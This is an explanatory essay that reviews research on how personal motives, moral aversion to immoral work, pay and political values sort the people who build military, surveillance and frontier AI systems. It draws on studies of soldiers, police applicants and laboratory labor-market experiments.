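# How personal motives select the people who build high-stakes AI systems

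## Self-selection, hiring, training and departure

High-stakes AI means AI whose errors or misuse could harm many people, namely AI built for weapons or surveillance and the most capable general-purpose models. The engineers and researchers who build it have mostly chosen this work over other jobs open to them. Employers then chose among the applicants, and some of those hired later left. Any of these steps can sort people by what they want or believe. If the sorting runs in the same direction for years, the workforce could end up with motives or blind spots that other engineers and the public do not share. Psychologists and economists have studied such sorting for decades, mostly in other occupations such as policing, soldiering and teaching.

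Military AI, surveillance AI and frontier AI each have their own workforce, and findings about one may not apply to the others because applicants face a different moral choice in each case. Anduril Industries, a US arms company, makes Lattice, software that combines sensor readings and lets a single operator direct many drones. Someone who joins Anduril knows that the product is for war. Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine that compares a photograph of a face with billions of images taken from the web. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train the most capable general models. A researcher at OpenAI works on a model that customers may use for homework, drug discovery or hacking.

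Arguments about the character of people who build high-stakes AI systems tend to conflate three questions: whether entrants differ from others who could have done the job, whether the job changed them after they arrived, and whether any difference, whatever its origin, affects the product's design. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a company could turn ordinary engineers into believers after hiring them, or it could hire people who are already believers but whose beliefs never affect the code.

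### The attraction-selection-attrition model

The organizational psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the best-known account of such sorting, the attraction-selection-attrition model, in 1987. People apply to organizations that seem full of people like themselves (attraction). The organization hires those who resemble its existing staff (selection). Those who turn out not to fit leave (attrition). The next applicants then see a slightly more uniform staff, and the cycle repeats.

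In a presidential address to a society of industrial psychologists, Schneider concluded from this that "the attributes of people are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior" (quoted in Jackson and Chung, 2008, *The People Make the Place Complicated*). Schneider also thought the process dangerous for the employer. *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) summarizes Schneider's argument that a staff that has grown alike becomes worse at responding to outside threats and changes. The organization stagnates, then declines unless someone works against the trend.

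Bretz and colleagues ran an early test of the attraction step. They scored students, most of them close to graduation, on fourteen psychological needs and then showed them two filmed job interviews. One company rewarded individual performance, and the other rewarded collective effort. Each student received a simulated offer from both and had to accept one. If people are drawn to companies that match their needs, the two groups should have differed in those needs. They differed only in the need for achievement. Choosing a company for course credit is a poor substitute for choosing a career, but the result gives little sign of strong self-selection.

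Later research has tested the model less than its fame would suggest. Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Do the People Make the Place?*, reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited the model and found 321 studies that based hypotheses on it. Only 77 of those tested any part of it, and just one published study directly tested whether the cycle makes staff more alike. Temple University's *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?* describes research that tracked employees of three South Korean companies, in manufacturing, banking and pharmaceuticals, and found that the spread of their personality scores narrowed. This is some evidence that the cycle can make staff more alike, but three companies in one country are weak support for a claim about organizations in general.

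### Five processes in one career

Schneider's three steps leave out what happens between hiring and departure. *Person-Organization Congruence and the Maintenance of Group-Based Social Hierarchy* (Haley and Sidanius, 2005) lists five processes that can align employees' views with their workplace: self-selection, institutional selection, socialization, differential reward and differential attrition. The paper focuses on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of how much a person prefers some social groups to rank above others, but the list applies to other attitudes too.

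Suppose Ruth is finishing a degree in computer vision and thinks her country's army needs better weapons. Two nearby companies are hiring, one that makes software for attack drones and one that makes software for reading medical scans. Ruth applies only to the drone company. A classmate with the same grades who dislikes weapons applies only to the scan company, though a high enough salary might have changed the classmate's mind. This sorting is called self-selection, and it happens before either employer reads a CV.

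The drone maker turns away those of its forty applicants who cannot get a security clearance, and its interviewers warm to Ruth because she once spent a summer at a navy laboratory. Haley and Sidanius call this step institutional selection, though employer selection is a plainer name. They describe experiments in which students and businesspeople played the employer and read résumés that differed only in a few telling details, such as whether the candidate had been a summer counselor at an elite private camp or at a program for poor children. Without needing to ask about politics, participants tended to send the first kind of candidate to jobs that served powerful groups and the second kind to jobs that served disadvantaged ones.

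Every week at work, Ruth hears officers describe how slow targeting harms their soldiers, but she never meets anyone who has lived under drones. After two years, she finds the case for more automation stronger than she did as a student. This is socialization, the effect of an institution's rules, incentives and peer pressure on the people inside it. Haley and Sidanius caution that staff may voice the institution's view to satisfy the people around them without believing it.

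Ruth's manager gives the best projects to people who talk about the mission with conviction. Ruth advances, while a colleague who keeps raising objections gets a middling review. This differential reward may affect the product more than its place in the list suggests, because it determines who leads the team. In the third year the colleague quits and Ruth stays, which is differential attrition. Haley and Sidanius judged the evidence for attrition at the time to be "both sparse and indirect".

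### Why a survey of current staff is not enough

Suppose a researcher surveys Ruth's company and finds that 70% of its engineers favor letting drones choose targets without human approval, compared with 50% of similar engineers elsewhere. Perhaps 70% already held that view when they joined. Or perhaps the company hired 100 engineers who were evenly split, and the job then persuaded 20 of the doubters. It may also be that nobody changed their mind but 29 of the 50 doubters left, so that 50 of the remaining 71 engineers, or about 70%, are in favor. The survey result is the same in all three cases, but an employer who wanted more disagreement would need a different remedy in each. Recruiting more widely does little good if the doubters then leave or change their minds.

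Haley and Sidanius describe research on university students whose attitudes to race either matched or clashed with the leaning of their major. The clashing group was larger among first-year students, but the matching group was larger by the third year. Some students may have changed their attitudes, and others may have changed their major or dropped out, but the available measurements were not enough to separate these possibilities.

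The simplest improvement is to measure people before they enter. *Military Training and Personality Trait Development* (Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues, 2012) used personality scores collected from German men in high school. Those who scored lower on agreeableness (roughly, being considerate and cooperative), neuroticism and openness to experience were more likely to enter the military later. Military training cannot explain that difference because the men had not yet begun it.

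To isolate the effect of military service, the researchers then matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had started out with similar personalities (Fradera, 2012, *Be all you can be*). Both groups became more agreeable over two years, as young adults tend to, but the civilians gained 0.32 of a standard deviation and the soldiers only 0.21. (The standard deviation measures how spread out scores are, and on a bell curve about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) The soldiers still scored lower in agreeableness five years after training.

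*Personality Change Through Military Training in Switzerland*, by Heitz, Annen and Bleidorn, used a similar design but found a different pattern. It compared 1,191 soldiers with 441 civilians around an 18-week basic training. The soldiers arrived more conscientious and less open-minded than the civilians. During training they gained more than the civilians in conscientiousness, extraversion, emotional stability and self-esteem. Selection and training therefore both raised the soldiers' conscientiousness relative to the civilians', and a survey taken only afterwards could not have separated the two effects. The sample shrank from 1,632 people to as few as 288 across the assessments. Together, the German and Swiss studies are good evidence that both selection and change occur, but they are a poor basis for predicting which traits will be affected in another workplace.

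Attitudes also have to be measured well before entry because, as Haley and Sidanius point out, people may adjust their attitudes in anticipation of joining an organization. If Ruth had begun to think like a weapons engineer while preparing for her interview, a researcher who first surveyed her on her first morning at work would have counted that change as selection.

### Following people and assigning jobs by chance

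Studies that measure the same people repeatedly, across jobs and over years, can show who leaves an occupation as well as who joins it. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, divided people in a German panel covering 2005 to 2017 into joiners, stayers and leavers. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations. People unlike others in their occupation were more likely to leave it, and those who stayed in similar occupations became more alike. All of these effects were small. In 2005, the average distance between two workers' personalities was 23.43 on the study's scale, compared with 22.83 for two workers in the same occupation. Among joiners, differences in personality, age and gender together explained about 0.3% of the variation in how much their new occupations differed.

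Broad traits may be a poor guide to motives, since a tidy, talkative person can still refuse to build weapons. Attitudes closer to the work could sort people more strongly, but this is hard to study because few people change their line of work. In *People and the Place*, Zubielevitch, Cheung and colleagues followed up with New Zealand adults after one, three and five years to test whether a preference for group hierarchy predicted jobs such as law enforcement, and whether such jobs predicted the preference. They found links in both directions, though not at every interval. Over five years, only 70 of 3,452 people moved between the study's two types of occupation, so the evidence on sorting depends on very few people.

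Matching and statistical controls can also miss whatever led one person to enlist and another to stay home, a problem that random assignment avoids. For most of the twentieth century, Argentina drafted young men by a public lottery on the last three digits of their identity numbers. In *The Long-Term Effect of Military Conscription on Personality and Beliefs*, Ertola Navajas, López Villalba and colleagues (2020) surveyed 1,133 men from the affected generations. A lottery number above the cut-off raised a man's chance of serving by almost 40 percentage points and did not depend on his opinions. Decades later, service had made men 18.3 percentage points more likely to accept coups against elected governments and 14.6 points more likely to support a right to bear arms. These estimates apply to men who served only because of the draw, not to volunteers.

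Only 6% of the men invited to the survey answered. That would bias the comparison if conscripts and other men had answered for different reasons, but draft-eligible men made up about the same share of respondents as of the population. A bigger obstacle to applying the result to engineers is that the conscripts were forced to serve. Someone like Ruth, who already agreed with her employer, may have less room to change.

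No company allocates engineering jobs by lottery, but one with more qualified applicants than posts could do so, and researchers could then follow the winners and losers to see how the job affects people. Randomizing the job advertisement would instead show how it affects who applies. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021), in *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, combined the two ideas in a study of primary school teachers in Rwanda. They randomly assigned local labor markets to offer either a fixed wage or pay tied to performance. After the recruits had started work, they held a second, unannounced draw among the schools, so some teachers who had applied for one contract worked under the other.

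To measure the effect of who applied, the researchers compared teachers who had answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract. They also compared teachers who had answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts, which isolated the effect of the contract itself. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations through teachers' effort and by 0.20 when selection was included, so most of the gain came from the contract's effect on people already in the job.

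### What "shared motives" can mean

Even when a well-designed study finds a difference, the result needs careful interpretation because the phrase "shared motives" is imprecise. Sometimes it means only that most of the staff give the same reason for working there, which is weak evidence of sorting. If 80% of a frontier lab's researchers want interesting problems, perhaps 80% of video game programmers do too. A claim about sorting needs a comparison group and is usually about the groups' averages.

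An employer's name is a poor guide to what any one employee thinks, even when two employers' staff differ on average. Suppose the two averages are half a standard deviation apart, which is a larger gap than the gains in the German military study. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), where d is the gap in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. For d = 0.5, the overlap is 2Φ(−0.25), or about 80%. A randomly chosen member of the higher-scoring group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the averages were equal.

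The same gap has a larger effect at the extremes. About 2.3% of the lower-scoring group score more than two standard deviations above that group's average, compared with about 6.7% of the higher-scoring group, nearly three times the share. If a few zealots set a team's direction, the difference in averages could understate the effect of sorting.

A shifted average also does not imply a uniform staff. Suppose that an employer takes the top 1% of applicants on some overall score, and that patriotism correlates with this score at only 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match. Assuming bell curves again, the average recruit will be half a standard deviation more patriotic than the average applicant, but the spread of patriotism among recruits will be less than 2% narrower. Strong competition for jobs can therefore turn a weak preference into a noticeable difference in averages while barely reducing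 the variation among staff. Schneider's model predicts that staff will also vary less, which researchers have to test separately.

### From the staff to the product

Even if Ruth's team leans further toward automation than other engineers would, the army still writes the requirements, and lawyers and military testers can reject the result. Her views have the most influence on details the specification doesn't cover, such as how high the software's confidence must be before it marks a vehicle as a target, or how prominently the screen displays uncertainty.

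Schneider expected the people on a staff to shape what the whole organization does, and expected the organization to do worse as they grew more alike. Van Iddekinge and colleagues report that several studies found the opposite, with more homogeneous groups performing better. This is not necessarily good news for high-stakes AI, because these studies measure how well a group does its job, and a like-minded team might deliver, on time, a working system that a dissenter would have built differently. A direct test would give teams with different views the same specification and compare what they build.

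## Moral aversion and pay

An engineer who dislikes building weapons may still do it for enough money. How much it takes depends partly on moral aversion, which is how strongly a person dislikes personally doing work that most survey respondents consider immoral. If people differ in moral aversion, the least averse will accept the lowest offers, so an employer could end up with a staff of such people without asking applicants about their morals.

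In 1776, Adam Smith argued that opera singers and dancers earned exorbitant sums because the public held their profession in contempt. He thought that if the prejudice faded, more people would enter the profession and the pay would fall.

### Who accepts at a given wage

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, turned the idea into a model and tested it with wage records, a survey and two laboratory experiments. The paper has since appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*. In the model, a worker accepts a job if

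w − c − θI ≥ u

where w is the wage, c is the cost of effort, θ is the worker's moral aversion, I is how immoral people perceive the job to be, and u is the value of the outside option, which is whatever the worker would do instead. The product θI works like a personal tax on taking the job. It is zero for a worker who does not mind immoral work, and zero for everyone if the job is not seen as immoral. The lowest wage a worker will accept is therefore c + u + θI.

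Suppose a drone maker wants to hire from a pool of ten equally skilled engineers whose aversions are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The immorality of the work is 5, and each engineer needs 100 to make up for effort and the outside option. The engineer with aversion 0 accepts a wage of 100, the next needs 105, and the last needs 145. To hire four engineers, the company has to offer a wage of 115, and it gets those with aversions 0 to 3. Their mean aversion is 1.5, compared with 4.5 in the whole pool.

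If the company grows and wants eight engineers, it has to pay 135, and the mean aversion of its staff rises to 3.5. Unless the supply of qualified engineers grows just as fast, growth weakens selection because the company has to hire engineers with stronger aversion. The model therefore predicts the strongest selection at a small employer with many candidates.

All four staff members earn 115, including the engineer who would have taken the job for 100. Schneider and colleagues point out that the people who mind the work least gain the most, and that they gain because other people's scruples keep them from taking the job.

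Suppose a scandal doubles the perceived immorality of the work to 10. The company would then have to pay 130 to hire the same four engineers. If it holds the wage at 115 instead, the engineers with aversions 2 and 3 refuse, and only the two least averse remain. A worse reputation can therefore lead to higher pay, a smaller and less scrupulous staff, or some of each.

However, extra pay is not a reliable sign of sorting. Schneider and colleagues prove that the premium can be arbitrarily small if enough workers care little about morality. If four of the ten engineers had an aversion of 0, the company could hire all four at 100. It would then have a staff with no moral aversion without paying a premium.

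The sharp cut-off in the example also depends on the engineers differing only in aversion. Suppose the engineer with aversion 6 has just lost a job, so that effort plus the outside option total only 80. This engineer now accepts 110, and the company can fill its four posts at that wage with engineers whose aversions are 0, 1, 2 and 6. Their mean aversion rises from 1.5 to 2.25. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that sorting becomes partial once workers differ in productivity, effort costs or outside options, as real workers do.

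### Pay in real jobs

The economist Robert Frank tested the link between morals and pay in his 1996 essay "What Price the Moral High Ground?", focusing on what attracts people to a job. He later wrote in *Ruthless self interest is not a good business strategy* that most people would like to leave the office each day feeling that they did something valuable, or at least caused no harm. An employer that can credibly offer this feeling has an advantage in recruiting and can pay less.

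Frank's data came from recent Cornell University graduates. IZA World of Labor's *Do responsible employers attract responsible employees?* describes what appears to be the same study. It combined graduates' salaries, courses and grades with a separate survey of how socially responsible people considered various jobs and employers. Among graduates of the same sex with similar courses and grades, those in jobs rated more socially responsible earned substantially less.

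Benedict, McClough and McClough (2006), in *The price of morals*, doubted that recent graduates had had time to weigh salary against conscience. They repeated the test on 440 members of an American association of business economists, many with decades of experience. Members in for-profit sectors earned $105,475 on average, 38% more than the $76,515 earned by those in nonprofit sectors, which included government and universities. After they corrected statistically for who chooses which sector, the gap grew to almost 150%.

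The correction nearly quadruples the gap, which is a reason to distrust the exact figure. The moral ratings were also crude. College students rated whole sectors, and their answers put government in the same middle group as banks and securities firms. Still, the result is in the same direction as Frank's.

A much larger study used official records for more than 100,000 full-time employees in Norway. IZA World of Labor reports that firms with a reputation for social responsibility paid less, almost entirely because they paid men less. The Journalist's Resource, apparently summarizing the same research, reports that these firms paid men 18% less and women 6% less. If women more often work in socially responsible jobs at every kind of firm, comparing firms could miss part of the effect on women's pay.

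In Switzerland, Schneider and colleagues studied pay in industries that people consider immoral. Before looking at wages, the three researchers picked six industries that they all expected the public to consider immoral, including weapons, tobacco and gambling, and added 14 others for comparison. Because this choice might have favored their hypothesis, they also assembled a second set of 50 industries. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis nominated ten of these, and the rest were chosen at random. Survey respondents rated how moral or immoral it is to work in each industry, and the researchers compared the ratings with hourly wages from the national labor force survey for 2010 to 2016.

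| Set of industries | Who rated them | Extra pay per standard deviation of perceived immorality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own 20 | 177 students | 14.8% | 6.7% to 22.9% |
| Second set of 50 | 45 students | 7.4% | 2.0% to 12.9% |
| Second set of 50 | 303 people broadly representative of German- and French-speaking Switzerland | 9.1% | 5.3% to 13.0% |

These estimates adjust for age, sex, education, experience, region and several other characteristics of the worker and the industry. They cannot adjust for everything that affects pay, and the figures for individual industries suggest that the omissions matter. Workers in the weapons industry earned about 41% more than workers in other industries before the adjustments and about 16% more afterwards. Banks and lenders paid at least 30% more after the same adjustments, although respondents disagreed about whether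 such work is immoral and on average rated it close to neutral. If moral aversion alone explained these premiums, the weapons industry would have paid better than banking.

### A laboratory job that harms a charity

Schneider and colleagues built a labor market in which only the immorality of the job varied. Study 1 had 240 participants, nearly all from a subject pool shared by the University of Zurich and ETH Zurich, a technical university.

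The researchers first measured moral aversion with a game. Each participant had to tell another player the result of a die roll that only the participant could see. Participants earned more money by reporting a higher number, but if the other player believed a false report, that player lost out and a donation for malaria treatment shrank. The researchers classed 66 people as less averse because they lied at least once for gain and never told a lie that reduced their own earnings. They classed the other 174 as more averse.

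Groups of six then competed over 15 rounds for work as advisers. Each adviser had a client outside the laboratory who had to choose among ten options without knowing what they did. Nine of the options would earn the client a franc and pay for one child's malaria treatment. The tenth would earn the client nothing and take a treatment away. The neutral job was to recommend one of the good options. The immoral job was to recommend the bad one and state in writing that it would save the most children. Both jobs took the same effort. Participants named the wage they wanted, and the computer hired the lowest bidders. After each round, everyone saw each worker's photograph beside their employment record.

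Less averse participants were 26.6 percentage points more likely to be employed in the immoral job in a given round (about 76% compared with 50%). There was no significant gap in the neutral job. Much of the difference came from people who would not bid. The more averse bid for the immoral job 61.6% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the less averse, and about a fifth of the more averse never bid for it. Refusing to bid meant turning down even 50 francs, when the neutral job paid around 3. Wages averaged 2.58 francs higher in the immoral job, and the difference grew over the rounds even as participants watched others earn the money.

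This is good evidence that immorality can cause both higher pay and sorting, but the sorting was far from complete. If the immoral markets had the same mix of people as the whole sample, the less averse made up 27.5% of the candidates and about 37% of those working in a typical round, so most of the people giving harmful advice still came from the more averse group.

Brun, Schneider and Weber (2020) publicly registered Study 1 three years after the sessions, so they had not committed in advance to one way of analyzing the data. They registered their hypotheses and analysis for the second experiment before running it.

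### When staying out does not reduce the harm

Study 1 left unclear why people would refuse the job. Refusing might leave the post empty and spare a client the bad advice, so it could have been a way of doing good. Refusing a real job often does no such good. If Ruth's classmate, who dislikes weapons, turned down an offer from the drone maker, the company would probably hire someone else. The classmate might prevent some harm by joining, for example by making the software display its uncertainty more clearly. Schneider and colleagues make the same point about tobacco and firearms, where a worker who wants to limit the damage could design safer products. People who care only about consequences should want such jobs, perhaps even at low pay. Sorting would then be reversed, with the most scrupulous people joining the most harmful industries.

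Study 2 tested this with 354 participants in autumn 2023. In the immoral job, workers sent Americans a false statement that played down how many children die from gun violence. They also moved donations from Everytown, which campaigns for gun safety, to the National Rifle Association (NRA), which lobbies against gun regulation. Only 11.6% of participants considered it ethical to help the NRA at Everytown's expense. In the moral job, workers sent the true statement and moved donations from the NRA to Everytown. The neutral job had no consequences.

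Computer players took any post that people would not take for less than 15 francs, so four posts were filled in every round. A worker in the immoral job could move 0.6 francs to the NRA, or pay 0.2 francs from their own earnings to move 0.4 instead. The computer players always moved 0.6 francs. Participants knew these rules. Someone averse to the immoral job could not reduce the number of harmful jobs by staying out, but could reduce the harm by taking one.

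Participants with a stronger aversion to immoral work asked for the immoral job 79.4% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the less averse. The less averse were also 21.5 percentage points more likely to be employed in it. One participant left the experiment and gave up substantial earnings, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations.

People like this seem to dislike taking part in the harm more than they want to reduce it. The job required a lie, and other participants could see who had taken it, so the experiment cannot distinguish a distaste for lying from guilt or concern for reputation. The result casts doubt on the hope that engineers worried about high-stakes AI will take jobs building it in order to make it safer. Some do give this reason for joining, but the typical averse participant in Zurich did not act on it, even though doing so was certain to help and required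 little sacrifice.

The moral job did not especially attract people with stronger moral aversion, and it paid no less than the neutral one. That fits poorly with Frank's account, in which people give up pay for work that does good. An earlier experiment described by IZA World of Labor did find that a good cause attracted more cooperative people. Participants could join a group that gave each member 50 Norwegian kroner (about 7 euros) or one that sent the same sum to the Red Cross. Those who chose the Red Cross groups then shared more of their money with fellow members, and kept doing so while cooperation in the other groups collapsed. The results may differ because joining a Red Cross group always cost money, which kept out people who did not care about the cause, while the moral job in Zurich required no such sacrifice.

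### What the hired workers did

Schneider and colleagues expected sorting to make immoral work more harmful. They suggest that a weapons maker might refuse to sell to conflict zones if its managers found such sales distasteful enough, but that managers selected for low aversion might not refuse. If sorting had this effect in Study 2, workers in the immoral job would pay to reduce the harm less often than workers in the moral job would pay to increase the benefit.

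They did so about 34% of the time, compared with 17%, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. The more averse group was still more generous. Across the two jobs, its members chose the costly option 40% of the time when hired, compared with 16% for the less averse.

The more averse made up about 46% of the participants but only about 37% of the workers in the immoral job. Multiplying that gap of nearly ten points by the 24-point difference in behavior gives a rough estimate that sorting should have lowered how often these workers reduced harm by a little over 2 points. The difference between the two jobs was several times larger and in the opposite direction, so in this experiment the job a person held mattered more than the sorting of people into it.

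The researchers offer three explanations. The immoral job paid more, so its workers could better afford the 0.2 francs. They may also have used the 0.2-franc option as a cheap way to repair their opinion of themselves, which psychologists call moral cleansing. Workers in the moral job may have felt that doing good had earned them the right to be selfish, which is called moral licensing.

Only the first of these has direct support. When the researchers accounted for wages, the gap fell to 9.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. They also compared everyone in each condition who had been hired at least once, and found that differences in who got the work could not explain the result. They thought of these explanations only after seeing the data and present them cautiously.

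The finding weakens the simplest worry about selection, that a company staffed by people with less moral aversion will build the most harmful version of its product. The worry remains because the experiment made reducing harm unusually easy. The option was on the screen, its price was fixed, and no manager objected. An engineer working on a targeting system may first have to notice that it asks for human confirmation too rarely, then argue for a slower product in front of a customer who wants a faster one.

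### From Zurich students to AI engineers

The participants were mostly students competing for a few francs. A professional salary could overcome scruples that 3 francs did not, or people could have stronger scruples about a career than about an afternoon in a laboratory.

Schneider and colleagues have some evidence about real careers. About a week before Study 1, the student participants rated how willing they would be to work in 20 industries and for 26 well-known companies. Those with stronger moral aversion were less willing to do work that other people saw as immoral, but the difference was modest. For weapons manufacturing, the researchers' estimates imply a gap of about 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100, or a third of a step on the five-point scale the students used. These are also stated preferences, and a student who says no to an arms company in a survey may feel differently about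 an actual job offer.

There is less evidence from people already at work. *Can companies pay less by doing good* describes experiments on two online job marketplaces, in which workers accepted lower pay after learning that an employer was socially responsible. The best performers responded most. If skilled engineers respond similarly, employers with a good reputation would have an advantage in hiring the people they most want. But Study 2 suggests that attraction to good work and aversion to bad work can have different effects, so the result may not apply to work on weapons or surveillance.

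Schneider and colleagues cite, as anecdotal evidence, recruiters who said that Facebook struggled to hire top talent after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of users.

A larger problem is that people disagree about whether building high-stakes AI is immoral. Nobody in the Swiss surveys rated AI work. On a scale from −1 (very moral) to 1 (very immoral), making weapons scored 0.60 among the second group of students and 0.45 in the representative sample, while making computers scored −0.07 and −0.28. An engineer who writes targeting software could reasonably claim to work in either industry. A researcher at a frontier lab is even harder to classify because their model has no single purpose.

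The basic model gives each job a single level of immorality, which works well enough for the laboratory's false advice. Ruth, however, thinks her country's army needs better weapons. If she sees nothing wrong with the job, I is zero for her, and she will accept 100 however high her moral aversion is.

Suppose the engineer with aversion 9 agrees with Ruth, while the other nine still rate the immorality of the work at 5. The drone maker can now hire four people at 110, with aversions of 0, 1, 2 and 9. Their mean aversion is 3, twice what it was when everyone agreed. Outsiders who consider the work immoral might conclude that all four lack scruples, even though one of them has the strongest aversion in the pool. The more people disagree about how immoral a job is, the less their willingness to take it reveals about their moral aversion.

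High pay is equally ambiguous, because it also reflects scarce skill. If every employer of computer-vision engineers has to pay 50 more, the drone maker's wage for four engineers rises from 115 to 165, and the same four accept because pay elsewhere has risen by the same amount. But if only the drone maker raises its pay to 165, all ten engineers want the job. The company can then choose among them on other grounds, and moral aversion no longer determines who joins. The high salaries at frontier labs are therefore compatible with strong moral sorting or with none.

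In a more informative test, a researcher would ask the same engineer for the lowest salary they would accept at two companies, such as the drone maker and the company that reads medical scans, with the same duties and hours at each. Skill and the outside option would then cancel out. An engineer who wanted 115 from the first and 100 from the second would be pricing the moral difference at 15. That could be the product of an aversion of 3 and an immorality of 5, or the reverse, so the researcher would also have to ask how immoral the engineer considers each job.

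## Political values and personality in police, military and security work

An engineer's politics partly determine whether they consider weapons work immoral, so two engineers with equally strong scruples may respond differently to the same job offer. Psychologists have studied for decades how political values influence who enters work that involves coercion, mostly among police officers, soldiers and students who might become either.

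### Social dominance orientation

Much of this research measures social dominance orientation, which is how far a person prefers some social groups to rank above others. In their New Zealand panel, Zubielevitch and colleagues asked people to rate six statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One was that it is fine "if some groups have more of a chance in life than others". They reverse-scored another, "We should have increased social equality", so agreeing with it lowered a person's score. The statements are about groups, so someone who only wants to be rich or to give orders won't necessarily score high.

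Social dominance theory predicts that people who score high on social dominance orientation will end up in hierarchy-enhancing occupations and low scorers in hierarchy-attenuating ones. Haley and Sidanius call an institution hierarchy-enhancing if it gives dominant groups more than their share of benefits such as wealth, or subordinate groups more than their share of harms such as imprisonment. Their examples include police forces and corporate law firms. Hierarchy-attenuating institutions, such as civil rights groups and welfare organizations, do the opposite. The label depends on the institution's net effect, whatever its staff intend.

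These are broad categories. In New Zealand, the hierarchy-enhancing group included estate agents, lawyers and sales staff as well as soldiers, police and prison officers, while the hierarchy-attenuating group included nurses, teachers and social workers. The first group averaged 2.47 on the seven-point scale and the second 2.12, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations. Both averages are well below the midpoint of 4, so people in hierarchy-enhancing jobs also mostly leaned towards equality, but less firmly. Part of the gap reflects sex, because men scored higher on average and 64% of them worked in hierarchy-enhancing jobs, compared with 27% of women.

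Haley and Sidanius describe similar gaps elsewhere. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), students with higher scores were more attracted to careers such as police officer or FBI agent and less attracted to civil rights law, even among students with similar backgrounds and levels of political conservatism. Los Angeles police officers scored higher than students and people called for jury duty, and public defenders scored lower than either of those groups. But students may not enter the careers they find attractive, and serving officers may have changed since they joined.

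### Students who intend to join the police

Better evidence on self-selection comes from surveying people before any police force has hired or trained them. *Late adolescents entering college intending a career as police officers* (Reny, Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a survey that American colleges gave to new students at orientation from 1967 to 2010. Of 13.2 million respondents aged 16 to 20, 108,400 named law enforcement as their probable career.

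The researchers chose 33 questions on subjects such as race, immigration, women's roles, gay rights, protest, crime and military spending. They preferred these to the social dominance scale because its items refer to groups in general. One item, "This country would be better off if inferior groups stayed in their place", leaves respondents to decide which groups are inferior. The researchers then compared intending officers with other students of the same sex, race and family income, among other characteristics. They also adjusted for whether students called themselves liberal or conservative, so the differences they found are between students with the same general political label.

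Intending officers gave more right-leaning answers than their peers on most of the questions. The statistically significant differences in that direction ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 standard deviations, with a mean of 0.11. That mean slightly overstates the typical gap because it leaves out the questions on which intending officers did not differ from their peers or leaned the other way. For instance, they were slightly more favorable to busing children between schools for racial balance.

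If answers followed bell curves, a gap of 0.11 would mean that the two groups overlapped by about 96%. A randomly chosen intending officer would be more right-leaning than a randomly chosen peer about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap. Even with a gap of 0.24, the groups would overlap by 90%.

Some of the questions may also be poor measures of politics. The researchers counted a low expectation of studying abroad as right-leaning, but a student who wants to police their home town has little reason to study abroad.

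These gaps are small, but they may be a large part of the difference between police officers and everyone else. Reny and colleagues compared them with the gaps that two other research teams had found between serving officers and the public. On average, the gaps among students were 41% to 50% as large. This suggests that a good part of the difference exists before anyone applies, and that hiring, police work and departures produce the rest. The comparison is rough because the teams asked different questions. Nobody tracked the students' later careers either, and some of the 108,400 surely went into other work.

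The link between planning to join the police and holding right-leaning views was stronger among men than among women on 24 of the 33 questions. Women who planned to join the police were less sexist and more supportive of gay rights than other women entering college. But like the men who planned to join, they held tougher views on criminals, drug testing and the death penalty, and wanted more military spending.

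Non-white students who wanted to join the police were also more right-leaning than their non-white peers on most subjects, though less so overall than white students with the same plans. Recruiting from a different part of the population may therefore change some of a workforce's attitudes but not others. If an arms company hired more women, its staff's views on gender might change while their views on defense stayed much the same.

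### Who changes occupation, and who changes their mind

The college survey recorded each student once, whereas Zubielevitch and colleagues followed New Zealand adults who were already working and whose average age was 48. They had data on 4,412 people after one year, 3,849 after three and 3,452 after five. Their models adjusted for age, sex, income, ethnicity, broad personality traits and authoritarianism.

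A stronger preference for hierarchy predicted working in a hierarchy-enhancing occupation three and five years later, but not one year later. Among people in hierarchy-attenuating jobs, each additional standard deviation in this preference roughly doubled the probability of having switched to a hierarchy-enhancing one. Even a doubled probability was small, because few people switched. Of the 70 who did so over five years, 45 moved in this direction, about 2% of those who could have.

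Occupation also predicted later attitudes. People in hierarchy-enhancing jobs shifted towards a preference for hierarchy, relative to people in hierarchy-attenuating jobs, by 0.06 standard deviations after one year and 0.08 after five. The three-year effect was not statistically significant, but the estimate was the same size as the one-year estimate, so the most likely explanation is imprecise measurement.

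Five years of drift equaled about a fifth of the gap that already existed when the researchers first compared the two groups. Most of the gap must have arisen earlier, when people chose their first careers or during the decades they had already worked. The panel cannot show which, because it began in mid-career. Family or friends could also have shaped both a person's career and the direction of their views.

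### Applicants who do not fit the pattern

People drawn to coercive work do not always prefer hierarchy. Nicol, Charbonneau and Boies (2007), as summarized by Zubielevitch and colleagues, found that applicants to the Canadian military scored lower on social dominance orientation than civilians, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Military students' scores then rose over a four-year training program. Applicants have a reason to sound fair-minded, so their low scores may partly reflect caution.

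In *Trust the Police?*, Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2016) had police applicants make decisions that, unlike answers on a questionnaire, could cost them money. Two German state police academies sent the researchers' invitation to everyone who had just applied, before any test or interview. The researchers compared 459 applicants with 959 students from high schools in the same region. Both groups had, or expected to get, the school qualification that these police forces require.

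In the first game, two anonymous players started with €100 each. The first could send €0, €50 or €100 to the second, and the experimenters tripled the amount. The second player could then keep everything without penalty or return enough to leave both players with the same amount. When the first player sent €50, about 82% of police applicants shared, compared with 75% of high school students. When the first player sent €100, the figures were 80% and 75%.

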